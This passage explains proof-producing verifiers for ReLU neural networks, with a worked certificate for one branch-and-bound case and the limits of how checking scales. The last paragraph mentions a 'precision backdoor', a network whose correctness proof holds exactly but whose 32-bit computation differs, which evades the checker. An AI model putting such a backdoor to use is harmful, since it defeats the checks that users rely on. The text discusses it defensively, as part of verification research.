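A verifier can also output a proof of its result for a separate, much simpler program to check, so that users need to trust only the checker. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 verifier of this kind by Isac and colleagues.

For a network of ReLUs, each closed case in a branch-and-bound tree can come with a short calculation. In the two-input network at radius 1, consider the case where both ReLUs are on. The margin there is 2.5 − 2·x1, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

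2.5 − 2·x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ 1.

Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is impossible. The verifier only has to record the multipliers, 1 and 2. The checker repeats the addition, using exact fractions if necessary, and confirms that the recorded cases cover the whole ball. If a case uses a chord, the proof must also justify the range the chord depends on.

Checking one case is easy, but the proof grows with the number of cases in the tree. The example with 20 copies of the two-input network needs at least 177,147 cases without cutting planes, and each needs its own calculation. Zhou and colleagues also note that proof production is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot test the many independent tools that do not produce proofs.

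A checker would have caught the bug that returned only the last result, because the proof would have lacked a valid argument for one of the wrong classes. It would have caught the average-pooling bug only if it had its own correct description of that layer. Neither a checker nor exact fractions would help against the precision backdoor, because the proof for that network is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer that rounds to 32 bits computes a different function.
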